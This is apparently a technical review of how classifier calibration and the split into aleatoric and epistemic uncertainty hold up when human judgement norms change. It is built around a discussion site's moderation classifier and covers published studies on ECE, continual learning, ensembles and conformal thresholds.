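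In the experiment, temperature scaling removed most of RoBERTa's ECE but little of its distribution error. It made large errors rarer but left fewer texts with almost no error. The average EntCE rose from −0.26 to 0.12, so the model went from too certain to too uncertain. This happened even though Baan and colleagues chose the temperature on the test data, which favours the method. To see how low the errors could realistically go, they built two artificial classifiers, each from a sample of 20 of the 100 votes per pair. The two classifiers had almost identical distributions of DistCE, and RoBERTa's errors were far larger than theirs with or without temperature scaling.

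DistCE requires many verdicts per post. With only one, DistCE is the distance between the prediction and that verdict, coded as 0 or 1. For a post that 60% of readers accept, the expected distance is smallest for a prediction of 1, so the measure rewards overconfidence. Baan and colleagues call DistCE a proper scoring rule, but this holds only if the share of readers who accept each post is accurately known. With five readers per post, a classifier that correctly predicts 0.6 still has an average DistCE of about 0.17, and with 100 readers about 0.04. Testing more posts doesn't lower these values, because DistCE takes the absolute difference for each post before averaging.

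Two readers per post are enough to estimate the squared error instead. If the classifier predicts p and the verdicts are y₁ and y₂, the site can average

(p − y₁)(p − y₂).

If the two verdicts are independent and a share q of readers accept the post, the expected value of the product is (p − q)². For a prediction of 0.9 and a share of 0.6, that is 0.09. Single products vary widely, but the chance differences cancel over many posts.

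### Keeping ECE with drawn labels

*Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) keeps ECE but replaces each example's majority label with one drawn at random, where each label's probability is the share of annotators who chose it. The paper averages ECE over 100 rounds of drawing labels. This measures the overconfidence a user would notice when comparing the model's confidence with one person's verdict. With these labels, the oracle's ECE approaches zero as the number of examples grows, so the example of Baan and colleagues no longer counts against the measure.

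Leznik (2026), in *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)*, calls ECE the wrong metric whenever the labels are probabilities, but concedes that a perfect model's ECE tends to zero when it is measured against labels drawn from those probabilities. In the paper's test, a perfect model's ECE stays at 0.115 at every sample size because Leznik uses a threshold to turn each probability into a fixed label, which has the same effect as a majority vote. Leznik also argues that ECE penalises a prediction of 0.51 by about 0.5 whichever outcome occurs. That is true of a single case, but ECE averages the outcomes in a bin before comparing them with the mean prediction.

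SMECE compares the mean confidence in each bin with the mean share instead of the mean drawn label. It is zero for a classifier that predicts every share correctly, even in a small sample, but the site would have to know the shares to compute it. If the site can pay for 10,000 verdicts, one verdict on each of 10,000 posts estimates each bin's gap at least as precisely as ten verdicts on each of 1,000 posts. Collecting ten verdicts per post is useful mainly for measuring errors on individual posts.

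Even with drawn labels, ECE can't detect errors that cancel out across posts with the same predicted probability. Suppose 50% of readers would accept each post in one half of a dataset, and 70% would accept each post in the other half. A classifier that gives every post a probability of 0.6 has an ECE of zero but a DistCE of 0.1. Tao and colleagues therefore also report the Brier score and the negative log-likelihood. In one of their tests on photographs, the recalibration method with the lowest ECE (0.72%) had a Brier score of 0.115, while ordinary temperature scaling had a much higher ECE (4.29%) but a better Brier score (0.112).

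They mainly asked whether recalibrating on majority labels also corrects confidence relative to individual verdicts. They first created three groups of artificial data points. Labels were certain in two groups, while points in the middle group had one label with probability 0.7 and another with probability 0.3. Temperature scaling on majority labels reduced ECE against those labels from 3.25% to 1.11%, but raised ECE against labels drawn from these probabilities from 6.26% to 9.64%. All the majority labels in the middle group were the same, so minimising the loss pushed confidence towards 1 there, although 0.7 would have been right. The fitted temperature was 0.62, which raises confidence.

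They then used ChaosNLI and CIFAR-10H, which has about 51 human labels for each of 10,000 small photographs.

| ECE against drawn labels | Before recalibration | After temperature scaling on majority labels |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H, ResNet-50 | 5.0% | 4.3% |
| CIFAR-10H, ViT-B/16 | 5.0% | 4.5% |
| ChaosNLI, RoBERTa-Large | 27.8% | 10.6% |
| ChaosNLI, DeBERTa-v3 | 36.0% | 11.6% |

Temperature scaling helped in all four cases, unlike in the artificial example, but the models remained overconfident. More flexible methods did no better with majority labels, whereas temperature scaling fitted to one label drawn per example reduced ECE to between 0.8% and 3.2%. This is good evidence that the choice of label caused most of the remaining error. The error on individual examples also grew with annotator disagreement.

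Two further tests, on photographs of skin conditions, showed the same pattern, with ECE still at 17% to 25% after temperature scaling on majority labels. However, Tao and colleagues simulated the annotators in these tests, and the simulated disagreement depended only on the diagnosis, not the individual image. The errors may therefore be larger or smaller with real doctors.

### Whether language models reproduce the spread of human judgement

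The site could save money by asking a language model for many verdicts on each post instead of asking readers. This would work only if the model's answers varied on the posts that divide readers. Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, using 2,000 Reddit comments. Three to five people had labelled each comment with one or more of 28 categories, such as annoyance, gratitude or neutral. The researchers collected 40 answers per comment from each of four language models that had no training for the task. For comparison, they included a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on this kind of data.

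The table gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's and the annotators' distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. The last column gives the rank correlation between the entropies of the two distributions.

| Model | Divergence | Correlation of entropies |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.56 | 0.23 |
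| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59 | 0.20 |

The divergence increases when a model chooses the wrong emotion or gives the wrong spread. Even on comments where all the annotators agreed, the four language models had a divergence of 0.31 to 0.56, compared with 0.10 for RoBERTa, so much of their divergence is unrelated to disagreement among annotators. Three of the four chose "disapproval" 16 to 27 percentage points too often, which would matter for moderation.

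The correlation of entropies tests more directly whether a model is uncertain about the same comments as people are, and it was weak for all four models. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model's answers more random, brought the distributions closer. But the correlation never exceeded 0.23 at any single temperature, and more random answers don't help much if the extra variation occurs on comments that people agree on.

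The small number of annotators makes all the models look worse than they are. If people are evenly split between two emotions and three people label each comment, a model that predicts the split exactly still has an average divergence of about 0.09. That is too small to explain the values in the table, and every model was scored against the same annotators' labels, so the comparison with RoBERTa is still informative.

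In an older example, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023, *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*) gave 28 language models 680 moral scenarios in which neither of two actions was clearly better. In one, the choice is whether to help a terminally ill mother die. Because wording and option order can change a model's choice, they put each question in six forms, and they sampled ten answers to each form. Most models were uncertain, as the scenarios' design would suggest. Seven, including GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, had clear preferences, with an average entropy that corresponds to a split of about 80% to 20% between the two actions.

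Scherrer and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences caused this. Such training can turn a small majority into a near certainty, which fits their explanation, but one of the seven models, Flan-T5-XL, had been fine-tuned only on academic tasks. Four of the seven also agreed closely with one another, so disagreement between models would be a poor guide to disagreement between people. If 80% of people favoured one action in a scenario, a model's 80% preference for it would be exactly right, but the study does not measure calibration because its scenarios are ambiguous by design and have no human vote shares to compare with.

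### When the norm moves

Suppose 90% of readers accept a certain type of joke, and the classifier gives every such joke a 0.9 probability of being acceptable. Over several years, the acceptance rate falls to 30%, but the classifier stays the same. The measured gap between the classifier's probability and the acceptance rate depends on which labels the site uses.

| Readers who accept the joke | Gap, new drawn labels | Gap, new majority labels | Gap, old drawn labels |
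|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 55% | 0.35 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 45% | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0 |

With drawn labels, the gap widens steadily as opinion changes. With majority labels from large panels, it stays at 0.1 until the acceptance rate passes 50%, and then jumps to 0.9, so a site that uses them gets no warning while opinion is shifting. A site that uses old labels never gets a warning. The estimated aleatoric uncertainty also stays the same, even though readers are now more divided.

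Old labels can also make a good update look bad. Suppose the site retrains the classifier on recent verdicts, and it now calls these jokes unacceptable with confidence 0.7. It is right 70% of the time against labels drawn from recent verdicts, a gap of zero, but only 10% of the time against the old labels, a gap of 0.6. A site that approves updates by their ECE on an old test set would keep the outdated version. Mixing old and new labels, whether in the test set or in training, favours a probability that matches neither period.

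A change in one norm may hardly affect the overall ECE. Suppose the norm changes for one kind of joke that makes up 5% of a site's posts. A gap of 0.6 between predicted and actual acceptance of these jokes adds at most 3 percentage points to the ECE. With 1,000 test posts and a noise floor of about 4%, the site could easily miss this. But the test set contains about 50 of these jokes. Readers would accept about 45 of them under the old norm and about 15 under the new one, a difference far too large to be chance. Checking each topic separately therefore detects a changed norm better than watching the overall ECE, though the site has to choose the topics in advance or allow for false alarms.

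### Evidence that norms move

In *VALUESCOPE*, Park, Li and colleagues (2024) studied norms in 13 Reddit communities from 2019 to 2023. They asked how a comment's tone affects its approval, measured by upvotes minus downvotes.

1. A language model rewrote each comment in several tones, for example from very toxic to very supportive, and kept the content the same.
2. One set of classifiers measured the tone of the original and the rewritten comments.
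3. Another set, trained on real votes in each community, predicted how many votes each version would get.
4. The difference in predicted votes between two versions showed how the community valued the change in tone.

From these predictions, they calculated how strongly each community approved or disapproved of a tone, and how much its members agreed. Approval of humour and supportiveness in both the Republican and the Democratic community rose steeply around the 2020 US presidential election, then declined until 2023. A libertarian community became more favourable to supportive comments over the whole period, and the election affected it less. In 2021, members of r/wallstreetbets, a community about risky investments, founded a less toxic offshoot. The offshoot's norms moved towards those of more serious finance communities, while the original community became more favourable to humour and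 less favourable to supportiveness.

Park and colleagues also tested whether the norms before 2021 predicted later changes. Norms that people felt strongly about but agreed on less tended to change more, as a theory from the 1960s and 1970s had suggested. The relationship was weak. Strength and agreement together explained 9% to 28% of the variation in later change, depending on the aspect of tone. Agreement added at most 6 percentage points to what strength alone explained.

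This is a reason for the discussion site to ask readers more often about topics that provoke strong and divided reactions. A site that keeps only majority labels can't identify those topics, because it has discarded the disagreement. But most of the variation remains unexplained, so the site also needs a random sample of other posts.

The changes in votes are only indirect evidence of changed labels. Park and colleagues analysed predicted votes on machine-written comments, and their vote classifiers picked the more popular of two real comments about 74% of the time. Votes can also shift because different people join a community, even if nobody changes their mind. New members and changed minds would both count as a change in the norm of the site's readers, but they might require different responses. The study measures approval, not the calibration of a moderation classifier, so it doesn't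 show how much such changes would raise ECE.

### Changed language and changed standards

A classifier can also become miscalibrated because the way people write changes. New slang may cause errors even if readers' standards stay the same. Retraining on recent posts can help then, and the old verdicts remain valid for old posts. If readers' standards have changed, the old verdicts are out of date.

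To separate changed standards from changes in the posts, the site can ask today's readers about a random sample of old posts. Suppose the classifier gave 1,000 old posts a probability of 0.9, and readers accepted 90% of them at the time. Today's readers accept 80% of the same posts and 74% of new posts with a probability of 0.9. The gap on new posts is 16 percentage points, of which 10 come from changed standards and 6 from changes in the posts. The separation is imperfect. If a word in an old post has since become a slur, today's readers would reject the post because the language has changed, but the calculation would count this as a changed standard. If the readership has changed as well, the site can ask some of the original readers again.

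Researchers who track harmful content over time often lack new human judgements and have to assume that something has stayed the same. Wu and Resnick (2024) compare two such assumptions in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*. The first is that the calibration curve is stable, so posts with a given score are as likely to be unacceptable as before. The second is that the distribution of scores stays the same within acceptable posts and within unacceptable posts, as under label shift.

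Suppose a classifier flags 20% of posts. Readers find 80% of the flagged posts and 5% of the others unacceptable, so they find 20% of all posts unacceptable. In a later month, the classifier flags 30% of posts.

- With a stable calibration curve, the unacceptable share is 0.3 × 0.80 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 27.5%.
- With stable score distributions, the classifier flags 80% of unacceptable posts and 5% of acceptable ones, as before. The unacceptable share s must satisfy 0.80s + 0.05(1 − s) = 0.30, so it is 33.3%.

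The first assumption shrinks the 10-point change in flagged posts to 7.5 points, and the second enlarges it to 13.3. Wu and Resnick show that the two estimates differ less when the classifier separates the classes better. Neither assumption allows for a change in readers' standards. If readers became much stricter while the classifier kept flagging 20% of posts, both calculations would still put the share of unacceptable posts at 20%.

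The calibration curve can change even if readers' standards don't, because covariate shift can change the mix of posts at each score. To rely on an old curve, the site must therefore assume that readers judge each post as they did before and that the mix of posts at each score hasn't changed.

Wu and Resnick used these methods to estimate the weekly share of toxic comments on news topics in 2022. They took scores from Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier, and fitted the calibration curve to crowdworkers' judgements of comments from August 2021. They estimated that 12.9% of comments were toxic on YouTube, 9.4% on Twitter and 7.8% on Reddit. Because the crowdworkers judged only the earlier comments, the weekly estimates can reflect changes in what people wrote but not in what they considered toxic.

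## How a changed norm distorts the estimated split

The methods for computing the split assume that all training labels follow the same probabilities. If readers' standards changed while the site collected its verdicts, the change can look like disagreement among readers. The classifier can also end up with very little epistemic uncertainty about an acceptance rate that is out of date.

### Change that looks like disagreement

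Suppose 90% of a site's readers accepted a type of joke before a certain date and 10% accept it afterward. The site trains an ensemble on equal numbers of old and new verdicts without dates. Half of these verdicts are "acceptable", so every member learns a probability of about 0.5. The estimated aleatoric uncertainty is 1 bit and the epistemic uncertainty is about zero, the same as for a joke that has always divided readers evenly.

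A verdict has an entropy of 0.47 bits for someone who knows the date, because the acceptance rate is either 90% or 10%. The other 0.53 bits come from leaving out the date. The table also shows two smaller changes, again with equal numbers of old and new verdicts.

| Acceptance rate, old → new | Entropy of pooled verdicts (bits) | Average entropy once the date is known | Removable part | Entropy of today's verdicts |
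|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% → 10% | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| 90% → 50% | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| 90% → 70% | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.88 |

The pooled estimate overstates disagreement among today's readers in the first row. It understates disagreement in the other two rows because the old verdicts there come from a time when readers mostly agreed.

The split also depends on how the site builds its ensemble. If it combines a classifier trained on the old verdicts with one trained on the new verdicts, they predict 0.9 and 0.1, as for the slang post earlier. The split is then 0.47 bits aleatoric and 0.53 bits epistemic, although the same verdicts gave 1 bit and 0 bits before. Adding the date as an input removes 0.53 bits of uncertainty whichever way the ensemble is built. But it can't help with the next change, because there are no verdicts from after that change to train on yet.

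### Old evidence and false certainty

In a second illustration, the site estimates the acceptance rate of one type of joke directly from the verdicts. It starts from a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible. After n verdicts, a of them "acceptable", Bayes' rule gives

estimate m = (a + 1) / (n + 2)

standard deviation = √(m(1 − m) / (n + 3)).

The standard deviation describes epistemic uncertainty about the rate. Suppose 180 of the first 200 verdicts are "acceptable", but the true rate then drops to 30%, and 15 of the next 50 are "acceptable".

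| Verdicts used | Estimate | Standard deviation | Distance from 30%, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 250 at full weight | 0.78 | 0.026 | 18 |
| Old counts cut to a tenth | 0.47 | 0.058 | 3 |
| Only the 50 new ones | 0.31 | 0.063 | 0.1 |

When all the verdicts have full weight, the estimate is wrong by 48 percentage points, yet the mutual information is only about 0.003 bits. New verdicts correct the error slowly. After about 2,200 of them at the 30% rate, the estimate would be 0.35, still five standard deviations too high. The source of the data matters, as in Young's example of the comedy forum, because further verdicts from before the change would only make the wrong estimate more certain.

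Cutting the old counts is a simple form of forgetting. The site multiplies all its counts by a forgetting factor λ between 0 and 1 before it adds each new batch, so a verdict that is k batches old has a weight of λᵏ. In the table, λ is 0.1, which still leaves the estimate 17 points too high.

Forgetting old verdicts makes the estimate less precise when the norm hasn't changed. Suppose readers still accept 90% of these jokes, and 45 of the 50 new verdicts are "acceptable". With the old counts at full weight, the estimate is 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.019. With the old counts cut to a tenth, it is 0.89 with a standard deviation of 0.037. This is the same loss of precision as discarding 180 verdicts.

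This loss is permanent if the site forgets at every update. With b verdicts per batch, their total weight never exceeds b/(1 − λ). At 50 verdicts a month, the limit is 500 for λ = 0.9 and about 56 for λ = 0.1. The standard deviation for a stable rate of 90% therefore levels off at about 0.013 and 0.040, respectively. A site that buys labels where epistemic uncertainty is highest may keep asking about questions that readers settled long ago. The right λ depends on how often the norm changes, which the site usually doesn't know in advance.

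### Carrying a posterior from one update to the next

Sequential Bayesian learning applies the same kind of counting to a network's parameters. It uses the posterior from one batch of data as the prior for the next:

new posterior ∝ probability of the new data × old posterior.

Exact updating gives the same result as training on all the batches at once, without storing the old ones. The order of the batches makes no difference, so exact updating, like pooling, treats verdicts from before and after a change as equally relevant.

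Kessler, Cobb and colleagues (2023), in *On Sequential Bayesian Inference for Continual Learning*, demonstrate this with a model that estimates a single mean from noisy observations. The true mean is −1 for the first 110 observations and 1 for the next 110. The estimate drifts towards the overall mean of 0, which is wrong for both periods. The variance of the posterior follows

1/new variance = 1/noise variance + 1/old variance.

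Because this formula does not include the observed values, each observation reduces the epistemic uncertainty by the same amount, whether it confirms the earlier ones or contradicts them.

Kessler and colleagues also ran 20 updates from the first period followed by 200 from the second, which puts the overall mean at about 0.8. They count the result as worse forgetting of the first task, since the usual goal in continual learning research is to do well on every task seen so far. The same result would be an improvement for a site that must follow its readers' current norm.

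The error arises because the model assumes a constant mean. Kessler and colleagues analyse one remedy, a model in which the best parameters drift a little at each step. Adding the variance of this drift to the prior before each update keeps the posterior from becoming too narrow, much as a forgetting factor does. For example, if each observation in the single-mean model has a variance of 1, the posterior standard deviation of the mean is about 0.07 after 220 observations. If the site adds 0.01 to the variance before each update, the standard deviation levels off at about 0.31. The posterior stays this wide even during long periods when the norm is stable.

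Exact updating is infeasible for neural networks, so Kessler and colleagues tested how well a close approximation works. They used a small network and five tasks, each of which involved sorting points in a plane into two classes.

1. Draw samples from the posterior after the first task with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow method that is regarded as the most accurate available.
2. Fit a mixture of bell curves to the samples.
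3. Use this mixture as the prior for the next task, and repeat.

The network classified every test point correctly when trained on all five tasks together, but forgot earlier tasks when trained on them in sequence. Kessler and colleagues attribute the forgetting to the fitted mixture, which gave too little probability to parameter settings needed for later tasks. So even with nearly exact samples, the procedure lost some of the epistemic uncertainty between tasks. They measured accuracy but did not track the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

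### Learning rates based on parameter uncertainty

Some methods use each parameter's uncertainty to set how much an update may change it. Ebrahimi, Elhoseiny and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty-Guided Continual Learning with Bayesian Neural Networks*, train a variational network and, after each task, scale the learning rate of each parameter's mean by that parameter's standard deviation. For the same gradient, a parameter with a standard deviation of 0.01 moves a tenth as far as one with 0.1.

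The table compares this with ordinary fine-tuning of the same kind of network and with joint training on all tasks. The first number is the average accuracy at the end, and the second is the average change in accuracy on each task since the network learned it.

| Accuracy / change (%) | Uncertainty-guided | Fine-tuning | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, five tasks | 99.6 / 0.0 | 93.4 / −6.5 | 99.9 / 0.0 |
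| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, alternating | 79.4 / −0.7 | 68.9 / −7.4 | 83.9 / +1.5 |
| Eight different image datasets | 84.0 / −0.8 | 43.1 / −23.1 | 84.1 / −1.2 |

The method protects old knowledge well, but these tasks never require the network to unlearn a label. If readers change their minds about a joke, the parameters behind the old label are probably among the most certain, because many examples supported that label. Those parameters would then be the slowest to adapt to the new label. Ebrahimi and colleagues did not test this case or measure whether the network's predictive uncertainty was accurate.

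### A separate posterior for each task

*Posterior Meta-Replay for Continual Learning* (Henning, Cervera and colleagues, 2021) avoids merging the tasks by learning a separate posterior for each one. A second network, the hypernetwork, receives a short code for the task and outputs the distribution of the main network's parameters. Training on a new task penalizes changes to the hypernetwork's outputs for the old codes.

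When an image's task is unknown at test time, the system makes a prediction with each task's posterior and keeps the prediction with the lowest entropy. Henning and colleagues compared this with variational continual learning (VCL), which carries a single shared posterior from task to task. In this comparison, VCL had a separate output layer for each task. They also tested a version of their system with fixed parameters for each task, which has no epistemic uncertainty. The table gives accuracy after five two-class tasks, averaged over ten runs.

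| Accuracy (%) | Digits, task given | Digits, task inferred | CIFAR-10, task given | CIFAR-10, task inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared posterior (VCL) | 96.5 | 58.8 | 61.1 | 16.0 |
| Fixed parameters per task | 99.7 | 70.9 | 93.8 | 54.8 |
| One posterior per task | 99.7 | 71.7 | 95.4 | 61.9 |

The separate posteriors prevented almost all forgetting, and the remaining errors came mostly from choosing the wrong task. When the system had to infer the task, adding epistemic uncertainty raised accuracy by seven points on CIFAR-10 but by less than one point on digits. When the system could assume that 100 consecutive images came from the same task, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose to 92.9%.

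Li, Barnaghi and colleagues (2019), in *Continual Learning Using Bayesian Neural Networks*, also store several posteriors but merge their similar parts. They choose the set of parameters whose predictions vary least, which is a purely epistemic criterion. In their tests on digits, they made this choice using 200 test images from the same task. Average accuracy rose as they divided the ten digits into more, smaller tasks, but fell for competing methods that also had no task labels.

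Choosing the posterior by its uncertainty works only if the task can be identified from the input, and no one can tell from a joke's text which norm applies to it. Suppose a joke has a 0.9 probability of being acceptable under the posterior for the old norm and 0.3 under the one for the new norm. The entropies are 0.47 and 0.88 bits, so choosing the lower one selects the old norm. A criterion based on agreement could make the same mistake. In the counting example, the old rate is based on 200 verdicts and has a standard deviation of 0.021, while the new rate is based on 50 and has a standard deviation of 0.063. The site would have to choose by date instead, which would give it the estimate of 0.31 in the last row of the earlier table, with an appropriately large standard deviation.

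### Vacuity and dissonance in continual learning

The methods so far measure epistemic uncertainty by sampling parameters. In *Continual Evidential Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Aguilar, Raducanu and colleagues instead trained a single evidential network on CIFAR-100, introducing 10 or 20 of its 100 classes at a time. To limit forgetting, they stored 20 images per class and trained each new version to match the previous version's outputs for the old classes. After training on each group of classes, they tested whether vacuity (lack of evidence) and dissonance (conflicting evidence) could distinguish learned classes from unseen ones.

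| AUROC | 10 classes at a time | 20 classes at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuity | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Dissonance | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Best comparison method | 0.62 | 0.67 |

Vacuity was lowest for the classes of the current task, higher for older classes and highest for unseen ones. As training went on, vacuity for the older classes rose towards that of the unseen ones. The images of the older classes had not become less familiar in the data, so the rise reflects the network's forgetting. Dissonance was very low in most cases. When it rose, it tended to be higher for old classes than for unseen ones, and combining it with vacuity sometimes separated the two groups better than vacuity alone.

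This experiment added classes but never changed a label. If an evidential network counted verdicts as evidence, it would have 180 pieces of evidence for "acceptable" and 20 for "unacceptable" at the start of the earlier example, and 195 and 55 at the end. Vacuity would fall from 0.010 to 0.008 and dissonance would rise from 0.20 to 0.44, so the changed norm would look like lasting disagreement among readers.

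Real evidential networks don't count this way, because the penalty in the training loss affects how much evidence they output. In a benchmark without any updates, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026, *probly*) found that two evidential methods consistently did worse than an ordinary single network when the most uncertain ImageNet predictions were withheld. The two methods were also among the worst at detecting unfamiliar images. This makes vacuity a doubtful basis for deciding whether a norm has changed.

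### Ensembles fine-tuned from one checkpoint

One way to update an ensemble with little compute is to fine-tune several copies of the current classifier with different random seeds. All the copies start with what that classifier has learned, including its errors. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, built such an ensemble of reward models from one pretrained language model. They gave each copy a new, randomly initialized output layer and its own random weighting of human comparisons between summaries.

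The ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated. To test its epistemic estimates, Gleave and Irving drew labels from a separate model, so they knew the true label probabilities. The rank correlation between the members' disagreement and their error was at most 0.36. Using disagreement to choose 4,096 real comparisons for training worked no better than choosing them at random. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because they shared a starting point, but did not test this.

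Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, provide more direct evidence. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times to get 25 reward models per task and model size. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. They then used one reward model to pick the best of several generated answers. Reward models from the same pretrained model also overrated the chosen answer, while those from other pretrained models gave it significantly lower scores. The gap persisted in larger models. Ensembles of reward models with different pretraining still shared some errors, such as a preference for very short summaries when the goal was factual consistency.

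Image classifiers show a similar pattern. In *Make Me a BNN* (2023), three networks trained from one checkpoint became more diverse over time, but stayed less diverse than three trained separately. One possible remedy, described in *RewardUQ* (2026), is an ensemble of small output networks with a penalty that keeps each one close to its own random starting point. Another is to vary the output layers. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) reports that five varied output layers gave a better epistemic estimate than fifteen identical ones. It also found that disagreement between output layers can't replace data on disagreement between people, so a model must be trained on such data to predict human disagreement. For the site, those data would have to be recent.

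Training every member separately does not guarantee diversity either. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) studies neural networks that process graphs, such as maps of road networks. Independently trained members made such similar predictions that the epistemic part rarely exceeded 10% of the maximum possible entropy. Their predictions stayed similar when the inputs shifted and errors grew.

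After a norm changes, every member of the site's ensemble may still give the old answer for jokes that are rare in the newest batch. Different seeds and separate pretraining would not prevent this if every member learned from the same outdated verdicts. The estimated epistemic uncertainty would be low because the members share a source of error.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to track both parts of the split through successive changes of a human norm. *Holistic Continual Learning under Concept Drift with Adaptive Memory Realignment* (2025) comes close. It compares the uncertainty of stored and incoming examples of the same class, and reports drift when the two distributions differ too much. But it uses the entropy of a single prediction, which does not separate the two parts. The software package by Hofman and colleagues can compute both parts and includes a case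 study on data streams, so the tools for such an experiment exist.

The calculations with pooled and outdated verdicts are exact for models that weight all the evidence equally, but how far they apply to a neural network depends on how it is updated. Retraining on a pool of old and new verdicts comes closest to the pooled example. Plain fine-tuning tends to overwrite earlier learning, so old evidence may fade much faster than in the counting example. Methods that protect old knowledge are more likely to preserve an outdated norm. This is an inference from how the methods work, because their tests score them higher for keeping old labels.

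To test these predictions, researchers could have many people judge the same posts before and after each of several changes in the norm, and update a classifier each time. They could compare the aleatoric estimate with the entropy of the current verdicts, and the epistemic estimate with the distance between the predicted and current acceptance rates. They would also need control posts on which opinion stayed the same, to measure how much uncertainty the updates alone add or remove.

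## How uncertainty estimates are checked and corrected after an update

After an update, the discussion site can check its classifier's confidence only against readers' verdicts. Which corrections it can make depends on whether it has kept labelled posts from earlier periods, receives new verdicts continuously, or both. The corrections researchers have tested on updated models adjust confidence or prediction sets, but do not appear to correct aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separately.

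### Recalibration with examples from earlier tasks

If the site recalibrates on the newest posts alone, the correction may not suit older topics. Li and colleagues tested a remedy, Replayed Calibration, on image classifiers they trained on a series of tasks. After each task, they fitted a recalibration method to held-out examples from that task and a small store of held-out examples from earlier tasks.

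The table shows results for networks trained with replay and recalibrated by vector scaling. This method multiplies each class's raw score by a factor and adds a constant, both specific to that class, so it can change which class the network predicts.

| ECE (%) | No recalibration | Current task only | Current task and store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split MNIST | 3.8 | 8.2 | 4.3 |
| Split CIFAR100 | 38.4 | 50.1 | 26.0 |
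| EuroSAT | 11.1 | 15.1 | 4.7 |
| Atari | 48.9 | 34.8 | 13.8 |

On three of the four benchmarks, recalibrating on the current task alone was worse than not recalibrating. A network tends to do well on the classes it has just learned, so those examples probably reveal little of its overconfidence on older ones. On EuroSAT, calibration error fell from 11.1% to 4.7%, the best result for any method on that benchmark, and accuracy rose from 81% to 85%.

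The store improved calibration in 34 of the 36 combinations of benchmark, training method and recalibration method, although Li and colleagues write that it always did. In the other two, ECE rose from 1.25% to 1.43% and from 26.4% to 29.2%. Recalibration can't restore the network's ability to recognize forgotten classes. After plain fine-tuning on EuroSAT, vector scaling with the store cut the ECE from 76.6% to 35.7%, but the network was still wrong on 85% of the images.

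Accuracy sometimes fell sharply. On Split CIFAR100, replay was 40% accurate without recalibration and 15% accurate with temperature scaling and the store. Temperature scaling alone can't change the network's answers, but Li and colleagues left the fitted temperature in place while the network trained on the next task, so it affected later learning. The site could instead remove the temperature before each update and fit a new one afterwards. Li and colleagues report one test of removing the correction, using matrix scaling, a more flexible form of vector scaling. Removing it lowered accuracy and raised ECE.

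### A separate threshold for each task

Shihab and colleagues also keep labelled examples, but use them to refit the thresholds of prediction sets. In the discussion site example, each forum would count as a task.

1. Set aside 200 labelled posts from each forum and never train on them.
2. After every update, use the new version of the classifier to compute the score of the true label for each of these posts.
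3. For each forum, sort its 200 scores and take the 181st from the bottom as that forum's threshold.
4. For a new post, include every label whose score does not exceed the threshold of its forum.

By the earlier argument about ranks, coverage is at least 181/201, or just over 90%, if the new post is exchangeable with the stored ones. This holds for an update of any size, because the same version of the model scores all 201 posts.

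The table compares this method with simpler corrections for Llama-3 8B, after fine-tuning on the sequence that mixes several kinds of change.

| Correction | Coverage loss (points) |
|---|---|
| None (stale threshold) | 33.1 |
| One threshold, refitted on the latest task | 12.8 |
| Temperature scaling for each task | 11.4 |
| One threshold, refitted on all tasks together | 5.6 |
| A threshold for each task, 200 examples each | 1.8 |
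| A threshold for each task, 1,000 fresh examples each | 1.1 |

A pooled threshold guarantees 90% coverage only for the mixture of tasks. Suppose two forums have 200 stored posts each, and the site uses the 361st-lowest of the 400 scores as its threshold. Of the 39 scores above it, 5 might come from the news forum and 34 from the comedy forum, where verdicts are harder to predict. Coverage is then about 97.5% for news and 83% for comedy. Shihab and colleagues prove that a task's shortfall is at most the total variation distance between that task and the mixture, and that it can reach this limit. A separate threshold for each forum avoids the problem, but the site must identify which forum a new post belongs to.

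The guarantee holds on average over all the sets of examples the site might have stored, so the remaining 1.8 points do not contradict it. Across sets of 200, the true coverage has a standard deviation of about 2 points. If the paper counts deviations in both directions as loss, chance alone would produce an average loss of about 1.7 points.

Some of the paper's other figures are harder to explain. For this model and sequence with refitted thresholds, one table gives an accuracy loss of 8 points and another gives 1.9. Refitting a threshold can't change the model's answers, so the loss should equal the 8.3 points of plain fine-tuning. The lower figure makes sense only if that run also used a method that protects accuracy. The paper also claims that its store of 1,600 examples takes less than 1% of the memory of ordinary replay. But with eight tasks of 10,000 training examples each, replay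 that stores 1% of the examples would need only 800. Neither problem directly affects the coverage results, but both are further reasons to wait for a replication.

### When the kept labels are out of date

Both methods assume that readers would still judge the stored posts the same way. Suppose the site has stored 200 verdicts on one kind of joke, 190 of them "acceptable". Its updated classifier still gives each of these jokes a 0.95 probability of being acceptable. The score is 1 minus the probability of the true label, so 190 of the scores are 0.05, and the refitted threshold is also 0.05. Every prediction set therefore contains only "acceptable". If 30% of today's readers find these jokes acceptable, coverage is 30%, even though the site followed the procedure exactly.

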